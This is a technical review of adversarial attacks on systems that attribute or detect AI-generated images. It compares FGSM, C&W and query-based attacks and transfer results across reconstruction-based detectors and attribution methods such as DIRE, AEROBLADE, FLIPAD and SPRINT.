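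SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The final score is the average over all windows.

The same noise lowers SSIM more on a smooth surface than on a textured one. With the usual constants, noise of 15 brightness levels lowers the score to about 0.95 in a patch of hair whose brightness varies by 45 levels, but to about 0.33 on a wall whose brightness varies by 5. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that their perturbations show up mostly in the background.

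The two attacks' perturbation sizes aren't directly comparable, because FGSM's ε limits the change to each pixel value, while the C&W figures are ℓ2 lengths. If all N values change by ε, the ℓ2 length is ε√N. A 1024×1024 image with three colour channels has N = 3,145,728, so √N is about 1,774. An ε of 0.0588 therefore corresponds to a length of about 104, and an ε of 0.1 to about 177. This assumes that both attacks altered the full-size image and that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

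| Change to the image | ℓ2 length | Root-mean-square change (out of 255) | SSIM | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0588 | about 104 | 15 | 0.874 | 27% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | about 177 | 25.5 | 0.719 | 47% |
| Adapted C&W | 100 | 14 | 0.883 | 11% |
| Adapted C&W | 260 | 37 | 0.657 | 25% |

One version of the paper also prints 11% for the larger C&W perturbation, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that errors rise with perturbation size. FGSM was more effective than C&W with either figure. At a length of about 100, it caused more than twice as many errors as C&W, and its perturbation of length 177 caused more errors than C&W's of length 260. The similar SSIM scores at lengths of 100 and 104 suggest that the conversion is about right.

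The FGSM lengths are upper limits. Clipping pixel values at black and white shortens the perturbation a little. If the software skips pixels when it shrinks the image, those pixels have no gradient and FGSM doesn't change them. The two lengths would then fall to about 61 and 104, and FGSM's lead would be even larger.

Random guessing among three generators gives an error rate of 67%, so the pipeline still did better than chance at ε = 0.1. According to Zhang and colleagues, accuracy falls to the level of guessing as ε grows further. An attack that steered images towards a wrong generator could raise the error rate above 67%, to nearly 100%. The error rate levels off at 67% instead, which suggests that the perturbation mostly destroys the evidence.

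Gaussian noise with a stated distribution of N(0, 0.01) gives a rough baseline error rate of 12.3%. C&W at length 100 caused about as many errors. If 0.01 is the variance, the noise was longer than the C&W perturbation, at about 177. That is the same length as FGSM at ε = 0.1, which caused almost four times as many errors. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the noise was only about 18 long, and the C&W perturbation was more than five times that length.

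### What the attacks optimise

Zhang and colleagues' version of C&W minimises

‖δ‖₂ − c · d(x, x + δ)

with c setting the weight of the feature change. The original objective depends on the classifier's decision, but the adapted one contains neither a generator nor a decision. It rewards feature distance even after attribution has failed, and it rewards it just as much when attribution is in no danger. The lengths of 100 and 260 therefore reflect the chosen values of c. They are not the shortest perturbations that work.

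The earlier example with two generators in a plane shows the problem. Generator 1's outputs form the horizontal axis and generator 2's form the 45° line, and the image (1, 0) comes from generator 1. If the features are the two pixel values, every step of length 0.383 scores the same under the adapted formula. Such a step can reduce the attribution margin from 0.707 to zero, but it can also move the image along the axis to (1.383, 0), which raises the margin to 0.978.

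In the real pipeline, the true generator's copy starts close to the original, so moving an image away from the original tends to move it away from that copy too. But it can also move the image away from every other copy, which may leave the ranking unchanged. In the invented case with distances of 41 and 69, a well-aimed feature change of 19 was enough. A change of 200 would fail if only a twentieth of its length pointed from the right copy to the wrong one.

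An attack also has to begin from some small offset, because at δ = 0 the feature distance is at its minimum of zero and its gradient gives no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues report that the ℓ2 version of the one-step attack didn't work, and they suspect the way they formulated the loss. The uninformative gradient at the start may also explain the failure.

FGSM's lead over C&W is a reason for doubt because it is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. An ℓ2 search that allows perturbations of length up to 104 could have found FGSM's perturbation, so it should do at least as well if both attacks optimize the right objective.

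Here the objective could explain why C&W caused fewer errors than FGSM, even if the gradients are sound. The feature distances that the two attacks reached would help to show whether it does. If C&W moved the features further than FGSM, feature distance is a poor guide to attribution errors. If C&W moved them less, its optimiser did badly.

Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a typical change of a sixth of a brightness level. The adapted version changed pixel values by 14 levels, about ninety times as much, and fooled the pipeline on 11% of images. We can infer little about the pipeline's robustness from that ratio, because only the first attack was optimized to cause a wrong decision.

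### Aiming at the decision

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, with knowledge of its details and no limits beyond the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use. They don't think running well-known attacks at their default settings is enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences.

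Zhang and colleagues went some way towards attacking the pipeline directly by using its feature extractor and adapting the C&W objective to it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show why that may not be enough. They examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of which had already had some adaptive testing, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. They needed no new attack techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

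A recurring fault was a loss function that is not "consistent", in their term, meaning that even optimising it perfectly may not produce an adversarial example. The adapted C&W objective has this fault, since an image can be as far as possible from its original and still be closest to the right generator's copy.

One of the thirteen defences decides in much the same way as the pipeline. It trains a network to place the features g(x) of each image near a fixed centre μ for its class, then names the class whose centre is nearest. A standard attack left it with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised

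‖g(x) − μᵢ‖₂²

for each wrong class i in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. In the pipeline, the copies found by the search play the part of the centres, and the corresponding attack would draw the image's features towards a wrong generator's copy.

Another defence uses generative models. For each possible class, it encodes the image as a random vector, reconstructs the image and the label from that vector, and combines four scores. The CIFAR-10 version works on features from an ordinary pretrained network. Tramèr and colleagues ignored the generative part and changed the image until its features matched those of a clean image from another class. This attack fooled both the classifier and an added detector every time, again with changes of at most 8 levels. The reconstruction step offered no protection once the attack had changed the features it used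 as input.

These results make a stronger attack on the pipeline likely, but we can't tell from them how strong it would be. The pipeline compares 352,800 features from an early layer, and matching all of them could take a larger change to the pixels than matching the output of a later layer. The pipeline also searches again after every change, so the copies move, whereas the centres in the other defence are fixed.

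The existing reconstructions give an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that changes each image's attribution. Replacing an image with a wrong generator's reconstruction of it gives that generator an exact match, if the search finds that reconstruction again. One can blend the original gradually into the reconstruction until the attribution changes. The distance from the original to that blend is the upper limit.

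Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it through queries. The pipeline's random starting seeds meet both conditions if the investigator draws new ones each time. A fair test would therefore also repeat the attribution of each altered image with different seeds.

Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the best attack on each image rather than the average success of each attack. FGSM at ε = 0.0588 fooled the pipeline on 27% of images, and C&W with a perturbation of similar length fooled it on 11%. If both attacks were tested on the same images, an attacker who could choose between them for each image would succeed on between 27% and 38%, depending on how many images both attacks fooled.

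Such checks are easy to leave out. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes testing random noise of the correct size. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre, and it contains the defenders' answers to that checklist. They had left out random noise because their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

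### Attacks that need only answers

An attacker can also do without gradients and simply ask the pipeline which generator it names. Decision-based attacks work this way. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe one that repeats four steps:

1. Start from an image that already gets a wrong answer. This can be the original mixed with enough noise, or an image from the class that the attacker wants.
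2. Move along the straight line towards the original, using binary search, and stop just before the answer becomes correct again.
3. Add many tiny random perturbations to this boundary image and ask for an answer each time. Average the perturbations, counting those with a wrong answer as positive and the others as negative. The result approximates the direction that leads away from the correct answer.
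4. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the answer is wrong, and return to the second step.

Each round should end closer to the original. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) notes that the method also works on classifiers without gradients but needs more computation. Most of that computation goes into the third step, which takes about 93% of the queries in the ℓ2 version, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023).

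Every query to the pipeline requires nine reconstructions. The table lists the number of reconstructions alongside the median length of the perturbation that Chen and colleagues needed to fool an ImageNet classifier. These lengths don't predict how large a perturbation would be needed to fool the pipeline.

| Queries per image | Reconstructions by the pipeline | Share of Zhang and colleagues' main test | Median length on ImageNet, any wrong label | Median length on ImageNet, chosen label |
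|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 17% | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 83% | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 180,000 | 333% | 0.84 | 10.95 |

Making 5,000 queries about a single image takes nearly as much computation as attributing all 6,000 images in the main test. Much of this work can run in parallel, but the steps of each binary search must run one after another. At the published settings, a full-size image needs 33 halvings in each round, and sixteen rounds use about 5,000 queries. If a reconstruction took one minute (an invented figure), a cluster of 480 GPUs would need between ten and eleven hours. The binary searches would take nearly nine of those hours and use only nine GPUs at a time.

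The actual number of queries could be higher, because the ImageNet pictures had 150,528 values each, about a twentieth as many as the pipeline's images. For B random directions in d dimensions, the estimated direction has a cosine of roughly √(2B/(πd)) with the true one, as long as B is much smaller than d and the boundary is smooth. With B = 100, the cosine is 0.02 for the ImageNet pictures and 0.0045 for a full-size face. Reaching the same cosine for the face takes about 21 times as many queries.

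The standard perturbations in the third step would also be far too small. At a distance of 100 from the original, they would change each value by about five millionths of a brightness level, a change that is lost when the attacker saves the image as an ordinary file. The pipeline's random starts may also change its answer near the boundary from one run to the next. The attacker would have to use larger perturbations and repeat queries.

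Because the pipeline shrinks its input, an attacker could also reduce the number of queries by searching for perturbations on the smaller grid, which has a twelfth as many values. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, Biased Boundary Attack, that needs far fewer queries because it favours coarse noise and adds the gradient of a surrogate.

This might make Zhang and colleagues' surrogate useful even though its adversarial examples rarely transferred. A surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.02 to the right direction would be as good as an estimate from about 2,000 queries on full-size images.

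### Expensive is not the same as robust

The number of queries an attack needs can protect a pipeline in practice. A police laboratory doesn't run thousands of queries for strangers, and an online service can limit requests or look for long runs of similar images. But in Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the method and the candidate generators. With copies of those generators, which were public in their experiment, the attacker can run the whole pipeline privately without anyone noticing the queries.

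A system's robustness depends on whether a small perturbation can fool it. Carlini and colleagues give two common measures: the worst loss that any perturbation within a budget can cause, and the average or median length of the shortest perturbation that succeeds. Neither measure depends on how long it takes to find the perturbation.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence, another of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied, illustrates the difference. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer of a network, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump and ordinary gradients become useless. Its developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a normally trained model and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps and reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%. The original evaluation had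 missed adversarial examples within the same limit of 8 brightness levels.

Two million evaluations per image are feasible on a small classifier, but on the pipeline they would take 18 million reconstructions, over 300 times as many as the main test. An attacker who holds the seeds fixed while computing gradients can avoid most of this, and needs new searches only to update the copies and check the result. Faster searches would further reduce the computation needed for the attack, as well as for every legitimate attribution, but they wouldn't by themselves increase the smallest successful perturbation.

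## Do other systems that decide by reconstruction resist transferred attacks?

Reconstruction-based detectors mostly don't resist transferred attacks, but attribution systems may. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduced three reconstruction-based detectors to about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, with perturbations made on other detectors. But their surrogates also worked by reconstruction, whereas Zhang and colleagues' surrogate was an ordinary classifier. *SPRINT* contains the closest repeat of the 2020 experiment. Perturbations made on an ordinary classifier fooled another ordinary classifier on about 90% of images and a reconstruction-based attribution system on about 1%.

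The systems' decision rules probably explain part of the contrast. A detector classifies an image by whether its reconstruction error is large or small, so a perturbation that raises the error can hide a generated image. An attribution system compares the errors of several generators, and raising all of them doesn't necessarily change which is smallest.

### One generative model per class

The system most similar in structure to the pipeline is a handwritten-digit classifier that Schott, Rauber and colleagues described in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). Their approach, which they called analysis by synthesis, uses one small generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each model by gradient descent for the input that best explains the image, then picks the digit whose model fits best. The pipeline works in nearly the same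 way, with face generators in place of the digit models.

Schott and colleagues attacked their classifier with gradients, with queries and with perturbations transferred from other models. They also designed an attack that exploits its structure by moving the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong digit's model. They reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST, and most of the adversarial examples they found looked like something between two digits.

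The digits may explain much of that result. A 3 and a 7 look different, so the best reconstructions from their models are far apart, and an attacker has to change the image a lot. StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 make very similar faces, so an attacker may need to change the image much less.

Later work applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Like the pipeline, a diffusion classifier ranks errors. It adds noise to an image, measures the model's error in removing that noise given each class label, and picks the class with the smallest error. Chen, Dong and colleagues reported in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) that such a classifier withstood adaptive attacks on small photographs better than adversarially trained networks did.

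### Three detectors and a surrogate network

Reconstruction-based detectors start from the observation that a generative model reproduces generated images more accurately than photographs. Jiang and colleagues tested three of them:

- DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn the image into noise and back again. It subtracts the result from the original, pixel by pixel, and a trained classifier judges the map of differences.
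- LaRE² works on a compressed version of the image. It adds noise once and measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise. Its classifier receives both this error map and the image itself.
- AEROBLADE uses only the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, the part that compresses images and expands them again. It passes the image through once and measures the change with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a neural network. A small distance counts as a sign of a generated image. There is no trained classifier, only a threshold.

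None of the three systems searches for a seed. Each produces its reconstruction with an encoder or a fixed procedure, so it has no random restarts and no searches that end in the wrong local minimum.

*Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) came closest to repeating Zhang and colleagues' attack on a detector of this family. It tested AEROBLADE with an attack derived from a surrogate convolutional network, according to Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer's *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026). The 2024 paper found the detectors it examined highly vulnerable in both white-box and black-box settings. It also concluded that many detectors hinder transfer through gradient masking, which a random starting point easily gets around.

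Gradient masking in the surrogate can make a transferred attack fail. If the surrogate's gradient is close to zero at the unaltered image, the attack has no direction to follow, but a small random step can move it to a point where the gradient is usable. Masking can't be the main reason Zhang and colleagues' C&W images failed against the pipeline, because those images had reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 0%.

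In the same paper, attack success also rose with the detector's accuracy on clean images, so transfer rates measured on cases where a detector already does badly reveal little about its robustness.

### Gradients through a diffusion model

Attacking DIRE directly requires computing how its output changes with each pixel, which means backpropagating through many steps of the diffusion model. Unrolling all of those steps takes a lot of memory. Jiang and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

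The method treats the conversion of image into noise as a continuous process

dx/dt = F(x, t)

where x is the state of the image at time t and F is computed from the diffusion model. Let a(t) be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to x(t). It obeys an equation of its own:

da/dt = −aᵀ ∂F/∂x

The attacker runs the conversion forwards and keeps only the final state. The gradient of the loss at that state gives the value of a at the final time. The attacker then solves both equations backwards in time, recomputing x along the way. At the original image, a is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

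For an image with a single value x, suppose F = −x and the process lasts one unit of time. The value shrinks to 0.37 times its starting value, so the final value changes by 0.37 for every unit of change at the start. The backward equation, da/dt = a, gives the same number, since going back one unit of time from a = 1 leads to a = 0.37.

The method saves memory, but the attacker still has to rerun the whole diffusion process at every step of the attack. An attack on AEROBLADE doesn't need this method, since backpropagation through one autoencoder uses few computing resources. Jiang and colleagues point out that all three detectors are differentiable.

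They trained each detector separately for four generators: ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM. Each of the four test sets contained 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. A 100-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve detectors to nearly 0%. With a limit of 1 level, AEROBLADE's accuracy was still about 20%.

Accuracy near 0% on such a test set means that the attack worked in both directions. For AEROBLADE, it raised the reconstruction errors of generated images and lowered those of photographs. An attacker who wanted to frame a generator would need the second effect, because the generator would have to reproduce an image it never made.

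### What 50% accuracy hides

Jiang and colleagues then used one detector as the surrogate and tested the resulting perturbations on another. In the hardest test for the attacker, the surrogate and the target differed in both method and training generator. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the target's accuracy after the attack, across the combinations of training generators.

| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy after the attack |
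|---|---|---|
| DIRE | LaRE² | 50.39% ± 0.71 |
| DIRE | AEROBLADE | 50.00% ± 0.00 |
| LaRE² | DIRE | 52.04% ± 4.30 |
| LaRE² | AEROBLADE | 50.00% ± 0.00 |
| AEROBLADE | DIRE | 49.27% ± 1.16 |
| AEROBLADE | LaRE² | 49.93% ± 0.18 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute these figures to a collapse in which the detector gives every image the same label. Half the test images are photographs, so such a detector is right exactly half the time, whether it calls everything real or fake. Random guessing would also score about 50%, but with 10,000 images it would typically miss by about half a point. AEROBLADE's scores didn't vary at all, which fits a single label much better. DIRE's varied by several points, so its collapse was probably less complete.

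Their other evidence is a test on images of pure noise. AEROBLADE labeled all of them real, while DIRE, when trained on ADM images, labeled all of them fake. The detectors thus seem to have a default label for images they can't handle.

The default answer matters to an attacker who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph. If the detector calls everything real, every such image gets through, but if it calls everything fake, none does, and the attack only causes false alarms about photographs. Both outcomes appear as 50% in the table. Separate error rates for photographs and generated images would show which detectors the attack helps to evade.

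The attack may also not have caused all of DIRE's errors in the transfer tests. DIRE's accuracy on clean images fell considerably when they came from generators it hadn't been trained on, particularly FLUX, and some of the tests may have used such images. Counting only images that the target classified correctly before the attack would remove this problem.

As a control, random noise with the same limit of 8 levels left DIRE and LaRE² with about 85% and 75% accuracy on the FLUX test set, so the size of the transferred perturbations doesn't by itself explain their effect. Jiang and colleagues say that noise "frequently" failed to neutralise the detectors, which suggests that it came close in other cases.

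To explain the fragility, they measured how far an attack moves a detector's features relative to their original size:

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the reconstruction error the detector uses, and x′ is the altered image. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the change was almost as large as the original error. An image differs only slightly from its reconstruction, so a perturbation too faint to see can overwhelm that difference. In most cases, white-box perturbations changed the features most, followed by perturbations transferred from a detector trained on another generator, and then random noise.

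Adversarial training helped only where the signal was more robust. After training, DIRE's accuracy under attack stayed between 0% and 3.4%. LaRE² reached 90.3% on FLUX but only 23% to 39% on the other three generators. Its classifier also takes the image itself as input, so some of the improvement may not come from reconstruction.

### Attacks on the autoencoder

Demchenko and colleagues attacked AEROBLADE and two of its successors, HFI and RDD, none of which has a trained classifier. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy of the image, which reduces the influence of plain backgrounds. RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy. Demchenko and colleagues ran each detector with the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, separately and together. When a detector used all three, it based its decision on the smallest error.

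They wrote two attacks. Let E be the autoencoder's encoder, D its decoder and η the perturbation. The latent attack moves the compressed image as far as possible from where it was, by maximising

‖E(x) − E(x + η)‖₂

The pixel attack maximises the reconstruction error itself:

LPIPS(x + η, D(E(x + η)))

Both took 20 steps, with limits between 1 and 10 levels out of 255. Demchenko and colleagues altered only the generated images, as someone trying to evade a detector would. At a limit of 3 or 4 levels, the detectors' AUROC generally fell to 0.5 (chance) or below.

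The sample was small, with 300 generated images and 100 photographs, but the effect was large and appeared with all three detectors. At a limit of 3 levels, both attacks left a structural similarity of about 0.96. In Zhang and colleagues' direct attack on the pipeline, a single FGSM step of 15 levels caused errors on 27% of images, at a similarity of 0.874. The attacks and images differ too much for an exact comparison, but these detectors seem much easier to fool than the pipeline.

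Like Zhang and colleagues' adapted C&W attack, the latent attack does not target the decision itself. It is good enough against a detector because an image far from its usual latent position tends to reconstruct badly, and a bad reconstruction counts as evidence that the image is a photograph. The pixel attack, which directly targets the reconstruction error, was clearly more effective.

Perturbations made on one of the three autoencoders also degraded detectors that used either of the other two, though detectors that used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder tended to be the most robust, regardless of which autoencoder was attacked. Replacing LPIPS with mean squared error in the pixel attack weakened it considerably, but it still worked on AEROBLADE, and it failed against HFI and RDD only when they used the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder alone.

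In practice an attacker may not need transfer, because someone who generates a picture with an open model already has the autoencoder most likely to identify the picture as generated.

RDD has an optional second score, based on the diffusion model rather than the autoencoder. On 100 Midjourney images, this score improved as the perturbations grew, because they moved the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. Adding it made the latent attack much less effective and the pixel attack slightly less so. Neither attack had targeted the second score, so these results are only weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

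### The size of an error and its rank

The invented StyleGAN example can show why these results don't carry over directly to attribution. Suppose a detector uses the same reconstruction distances and calls an image generated if the smallest is below 60. An attacker then moves the image's features by 50 in a direction that none of the generators can reproduce, which adds 2,500 to each squared distance.

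| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to StyleGAN | 41 | 64.7 |
| Distance to StyleGAN2 | 69 | 85.2 |
| Distance to ProgressiveGAN | 109 | 119.9 |
| Detector's answer | Generated | Real |
| Attribution | StyleGAN | StyleGAN |

The perturbation fools the detector but leaves the attribution unchanged, because it raises the reconstruction error equally for all candidates and so doesn't change their ranking. Transfer between detectors is comparatively easy for the same reason. The perturbation only has to make the image hard to reconstruct for both the surrogate and the target, and similar kinds of disturbance are likely to do this for any autoencoder.

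Demchenko and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that ranking protects a system from every transferred attack. When they attacked the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux, detection with that autoencoder suffered most, presumably because its errors rose more than the others'. If an attack mainly raises the true generator's error, it can change the ranking.

One could test this directly with their released data by recording which of the three autoencoders reconstructs each generated image best, before and after the attack. This takes one pass per image and autoencoder, with no search. One would first need to check accuracy on unattacked images, because the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoders generally produce smaller errors than older ones. A simple ranking would therefore favour them, much as it favoured the larger generator in Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment.

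Even this test would leave out the seed search and its failures, and an autoencoder can reproduce many changes to an image that a GAN can't. The test also wouldn't show what happens when the surrogate is an ordinary classifier, because the perturbations come from an autoencoder.

### One generator against the rest

Attribution can also use a threshold. *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) studies how a developer can tell whether an image came from one particular model or from any other source, including unknown models. It adapts the pipeline's seed search to this question, keeping the distance based on Inception-V3 and running ten random starts of 1,000 steps each. The adapted method attributes an image to the model if its reconstruction distance is below a threshold.

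The adapted method did badly on two sets of images from small GANs. Its accuracy was between 50% and 53% for seven of the eight models, where guessing gives 50%, and 78% for the eighth. The distances contained some information, with AUROC ranging from 0.56 to 0.99. But Laszkiewicz and colleagues had set the threshold so that only 0.5% of a model's own images would fail, and at that threshold nearly all images from other sources passed too.

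Zhang and colleagues reached 97.62% by comparing a similar distance across generators. Unlike a fixed threshold, this comparison allows for some images being hard to copy. But Laszkiewicz and colleagues also used older GANs and images of only 64×64 pixels, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

Their own method, FLIPAD, replaces the full search with an easier one. It undoes only the generator's last layer and looks for plausible activations just before it:

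minimise ‖G_L(z) − o‖₂² + λ‖z − z̄‖₁

G_L is the last linear layer, o is the image with the final activation function undone, and z̄ is the average activation for images the model generated. The first term requires the activations to reproduce the image. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most of them close to their usual values. An anomaly detector then checks whether the resulting activations are normal for this model.

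This problem is convex, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues prove that for a typical convolutional layer it has a single solution with probability 1. The search therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum and needs no restarts. FLIPAD's average accuracy was above 97.5% for each of the eight small GANs.

Their robustness test covered blur, cropping, random noise and JPEG compression, and they trained the detector on images altered in the same way. On faces, accuracy stayed above 98% under blur and cropping but fell to 83% and 81% at two JPEG settings, and to 76% and 69% at two noise levels. A simpler anomaly detector that used the shrunken image directly had 84% and 80% accuracy under the same noise, so inverting the layer made the system more sensitive to fine disturbances.

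None of these changes was designed to cause a wrong decision, so the test doesn't show how well FLIPAD would resist an adversarial example. A direct attack looks feasible for anyone who has the model's weights, because the solution to FLIPAD's reconstruction problem is piecewise linear in the image and so has a usable gradient almost everywhere. Avoiding the difficult search makes FLIPAD faster and more reliable, but it also removes an obstacle for the attacker.

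### Hiding the task

*SPRINT* changes what the system reconstructs and keeps the choice secret. For each generator, the investigator uses a secret key to select 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256×256 image. A small convolutional network, trained only on images from that generator, learns to predict these values from the whole image. To attribute a new image, the investigator runs every network and names the generator whose network has the smallest error.

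The system therefore ranks reconstruction errors, as the pipeline does, but without a seed search. Each network predicts in a single pass and is differentiable throughout.

The main test used twelve face generators, a mix of GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders. *SPRINT* attributed 99.17% of clean images correctly. In what the paper calls a surrogate attribution attack, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier on labelled images without knowing the target's method. The attacker then alters images over 50 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. This is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a stronger attack. The paper also ran the attack against seven other attribution methods, five of which are in the table.

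| Attribution method | Clean accuracy | Fooled through the surrogate classifier | Fooled by an attack that knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifier | 98.38% | 89.83% | 100% |
| Cosine-transform features | 93.57% | 91.67% | 100% |
| ManiFPT on frequencies | 85.08% | 74.29% | 31.59% |
| ManiFPT on learned features | 85.10% | 62.19% | 85.36% |
| ManiFPT on colour values | 64.24% | 2.92% | 95.36% |
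| *SPRINT* | 99.17% | 1.02% | 0.54% with a guessed key, 68.90% with all 32 positions known |

The success rates count only images that the method had attributed correctly before the attack. The first row is the control that Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked. A second ordinary classifier lost most of its accuracy, so the perturbations could transfer. A weak attack alone therefore doesn't explain their failure against *SPRINT*.

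The most likely reason for the 1.02% is that predicting particular pixel values draws on different evidence from telling generators apart, as the trace-based explanation of Zhang and colleagues' result would suggest. Secrecy can't explain it, because the surrogate classifier doesn't use the 32 positions and would produce the same perturbations if the investigator published them. A non-differentiable search can't explain it either, because *SPRINT* doesn't use one.

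The three versions of ManiFPT, an existing fingerprint method, support this. They differ mainly in how they represent the image, and the surrogate fooled them on 3%, 62% and 74% of images. The version that resisted the surrogate fell to an attack that knew the method on 95% of images. A system can therefore look robust to a surrogate classifier and be very weak to a direct attack even when it isn't built like the pipeline. (This version was also right on only 64% of clean images.)

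The key matters against attackers who know how *SPRINT* works. They can train networks of the same design on the same generators, but they have to guess the positions, and only about one random guess in 190 shares any position with the true set. Perturbations made on such networks fooled *SPRINT* on 0.54% of images, and made it name a generator of the attacker's choice on 0.10%. They transferred no better than perturbations made on an ordinary classifier, although these networks resembled *SPRINT* far more closely.

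Protection declined as the positions leaked out:

| Positions known to the attacker | Wrong generator named | Attacker's chosen generator named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.42% | 3.18% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.62% | 5.50% |
| 32 of 32 | 68.90% | 36.88% |

Even in the last row, the attacker works with a surrogate for the investigator's networks, so someone with the actual networks could probably do better. Ranking reconstruction errors thus gives limited protection once the attacker knows the task, and the pipeline's task is public apart from the random starts.

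A harder test used six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in the amount and augmentation of their training data. *SPRINT* correctly attributed 98.83% of clean images, and the attack transferred from the surrogate classifier fooled it on 0.94%. The same attack fooled the ordinary convolutional classifier on 85.50% of images and led it to attribute 54.39% to the attacker's chosen model, so a transferred attack can easily frame a model when the candidates are closely related.

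All of these attacks were offline, so the attackers never saw the real system's answer to an altered image. A query attack in the style of HopSkipJumpAttack would use those answers, and it needs neither the key nor a surrogate. *SPRINT* can also check whether an image fits one claimed model by comparing a single error with a threshold. This mode separated the six StyleGAN2 versions with an average AUROC of 99.30%, but the paper didn't test it against adversarial examples. Because the decision depends on the size of one error, an attacker who only wants a genuine image rejected might succeed with a perturbation that just makes the hidden values harder to predict.
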